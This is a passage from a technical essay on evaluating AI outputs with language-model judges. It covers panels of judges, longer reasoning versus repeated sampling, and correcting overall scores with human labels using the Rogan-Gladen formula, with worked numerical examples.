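| Method | Kendall's tau with human scores |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights fitted to human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

The plain average was worse than the best single judge, as in Kohli's tests. The gain came from training predictors to choose which judge to use on each item, which took 60% of the labelled data. The predictors carried over only partly to new subjects, so an evaluator with a different task would probably need new labels.

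Panels can also help when the judges' scores are wrong in opposite directions. For example, if three judges have biases of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 points, the bias of their average is only +0.07. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on several scales. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low, and changing the model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. These improvements were small in absolute terms, because the judges' average ratings were already within about 0.11 points of the human ones on a seven-point scale. Averaging would have helped little on the ELLIPSE essays, where Jev and the three language models all scored too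 low.

Panels can also make verdicts more consistent. On the SAGE test, Feng and colleagues found that two panels of three models reduced inconsistency by 2% to 15% compared with their best members. Verdicts usually became less consistent when copies of one model debated them. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts when the two answers were swapped from 13% to 33% on the easier questions. These results concern consistency, not accuracy.

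### Longer reasoning instead of more samples

Longer reasoning can remove errors that repeated sampling cannot, if the judge can find the mistake but does not check for it in a short evaluation.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two uses of compute directly. They ran small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, with several outputs combined at three times the compute, and with reasoning switched on. The judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench in both orders. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

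| Category | Reasoning off | Combined outputs, 3 times the compute | Reasoning on | Compute with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 77.8% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Combining outputs added at most 1.6 points on the three harder categories, while reasoning added 3.5 to 19.0 points with less compute. On Chat Hard, which contains subtle comparisons, reasoning corrected the verdict on 22.5% of pairs and made a correct verdict wrong on 4.0%. Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, raising the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after a swap from 83% to 91%.

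On Safety, written criteria worked better than reasoning. They raised accuracy to 95.3% with 1.3 times the compute, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy the judge cannot infer. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too weak to judge reliably and stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than guessing.

Increasing the reasoning effort of a judge that already reasons has produced much smaller changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, at low and medium effort. The average difference in accuracy was 0.1 points. However, every judge was given the correct answer, average accuracy was already 96.5%, and the researchers took most reference labels from the judges' own consensus. The result is good evidence that low effort is enough when the judge has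 the correct answer, but it is weak evidence about judging without it.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested higher effort on tasks without an answer key. When they raised the effort of the three language-model judges from default to high, the judges repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, up from 96.0%. Costs rose by about 24% for Luna and 41% for DeepSeek, and doubled for Gemini. In the SAGE test, Feng and colleagues found what they call a minor improvement in gpt-oss-120b's consistency when they raised its effort from low to high. They got a clearer gain by having the judge write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which cut contradictions between the two orders of presenting a pair by 16%.

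Reasoning can make judges' errors more alike. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. An evaluator should therefore test reasoning on labelled items by comparing one longer evaluation with as many short ones as the same money buys.

### Correcting an overall score with human labels

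An evaluator who only needs an overall score can leave the judge's errors in place and correct for their average effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction works for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability $q_1$ and rejects an incorrect one with probability $q_0$. The share it accepts overall, *p*, includes correct answers that it accepts rightly and incorrect ones that it accepts by mistake:

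$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the corrected score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a system's answers, and that on a separate set of answers with human labels, it accepted 90% of the correct ones and rejected 70% of the incorrect ones. The corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. As a check, if 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 450 of those and 150 of the other 500, for a total of 600, or 60%.

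This judge overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between systems. The raw score rises by only $q_0 + q_1 - 1 = 0.6$ points for each point of true accuracy, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

### How many labels the correction needs

The correction adds uncertainty, because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are themselves estimates. With *n* judged answers, and $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers in the labelled set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

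$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Suppose the example has 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind. The corrected score is then 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The uncorrected score of 60% has a margin of only 3 points, but that interval doesn't contain the true value. Judging an unlimited number of answers would reduce the corrected margin only to 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

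Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. Their judge has the same error rates as here and the raw score is 30%, so the corrected score is zero. The interval is short partly because it cannot extend below zero. For the raw score of 60%, the same formula requires about 640 labels for an interval 10 points wide.

With that many labels, the evaluator might do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 random answers from the system, the margin of error would be 7 points, compared with 9 or 10 for the corrected score. When $q_0$ and $q_1$ are equal, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat direct labelling. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the correction beats direct labelling for systems with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on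 Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction is more attractive when the evaluator can reuse the labels. A team that tests a new version of its product every week would need new human labels each time to measure accuracy directly, but it can apply the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ to every version if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the team changes the judge's model, prompt, *k* or aggregation rule, it needs a new pilot and new estimates of both rates.

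### When the correction itself is biased

A simpler correction subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels from the judge's score. It is part of a broader method called prediction-powered inference and can be more precise than the formula above, but it assumes that the average difference is the same in the labelled set and the new data. In the example, the judge's score is 10 points too high when half the answers are correct. If the next version of the product gets 80% right, the judge accepts 78% of its answers, and subtracting 10 points gives 68%. The formula gives the correct figure, (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 80%.

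The formula makes a weaker assumption, that $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same, but this can also fail. Suppose a second system is also right half the time but writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge accepts 45% of them instead of 30%. Its raw score is 67.5%, and correcting that with the old error rates gives 62.5% instead of the true 50%. Labelling some answers from each system would reveal the difference in error rates.

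Corrections of this kind can make the total accurate, but they leave each verdict unchanged, so an answer the judge wrongly accepted stays accepted. To improve individual verdicts, an evaluator can use human labels to train the judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared a majority vote of eight untrained judges with a single Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences. The majority vote matched the human choice 47.9% and 50.4% of the time in two conditions, with ties as a third possible verdict. The trained judge was significantly more accurate in both.
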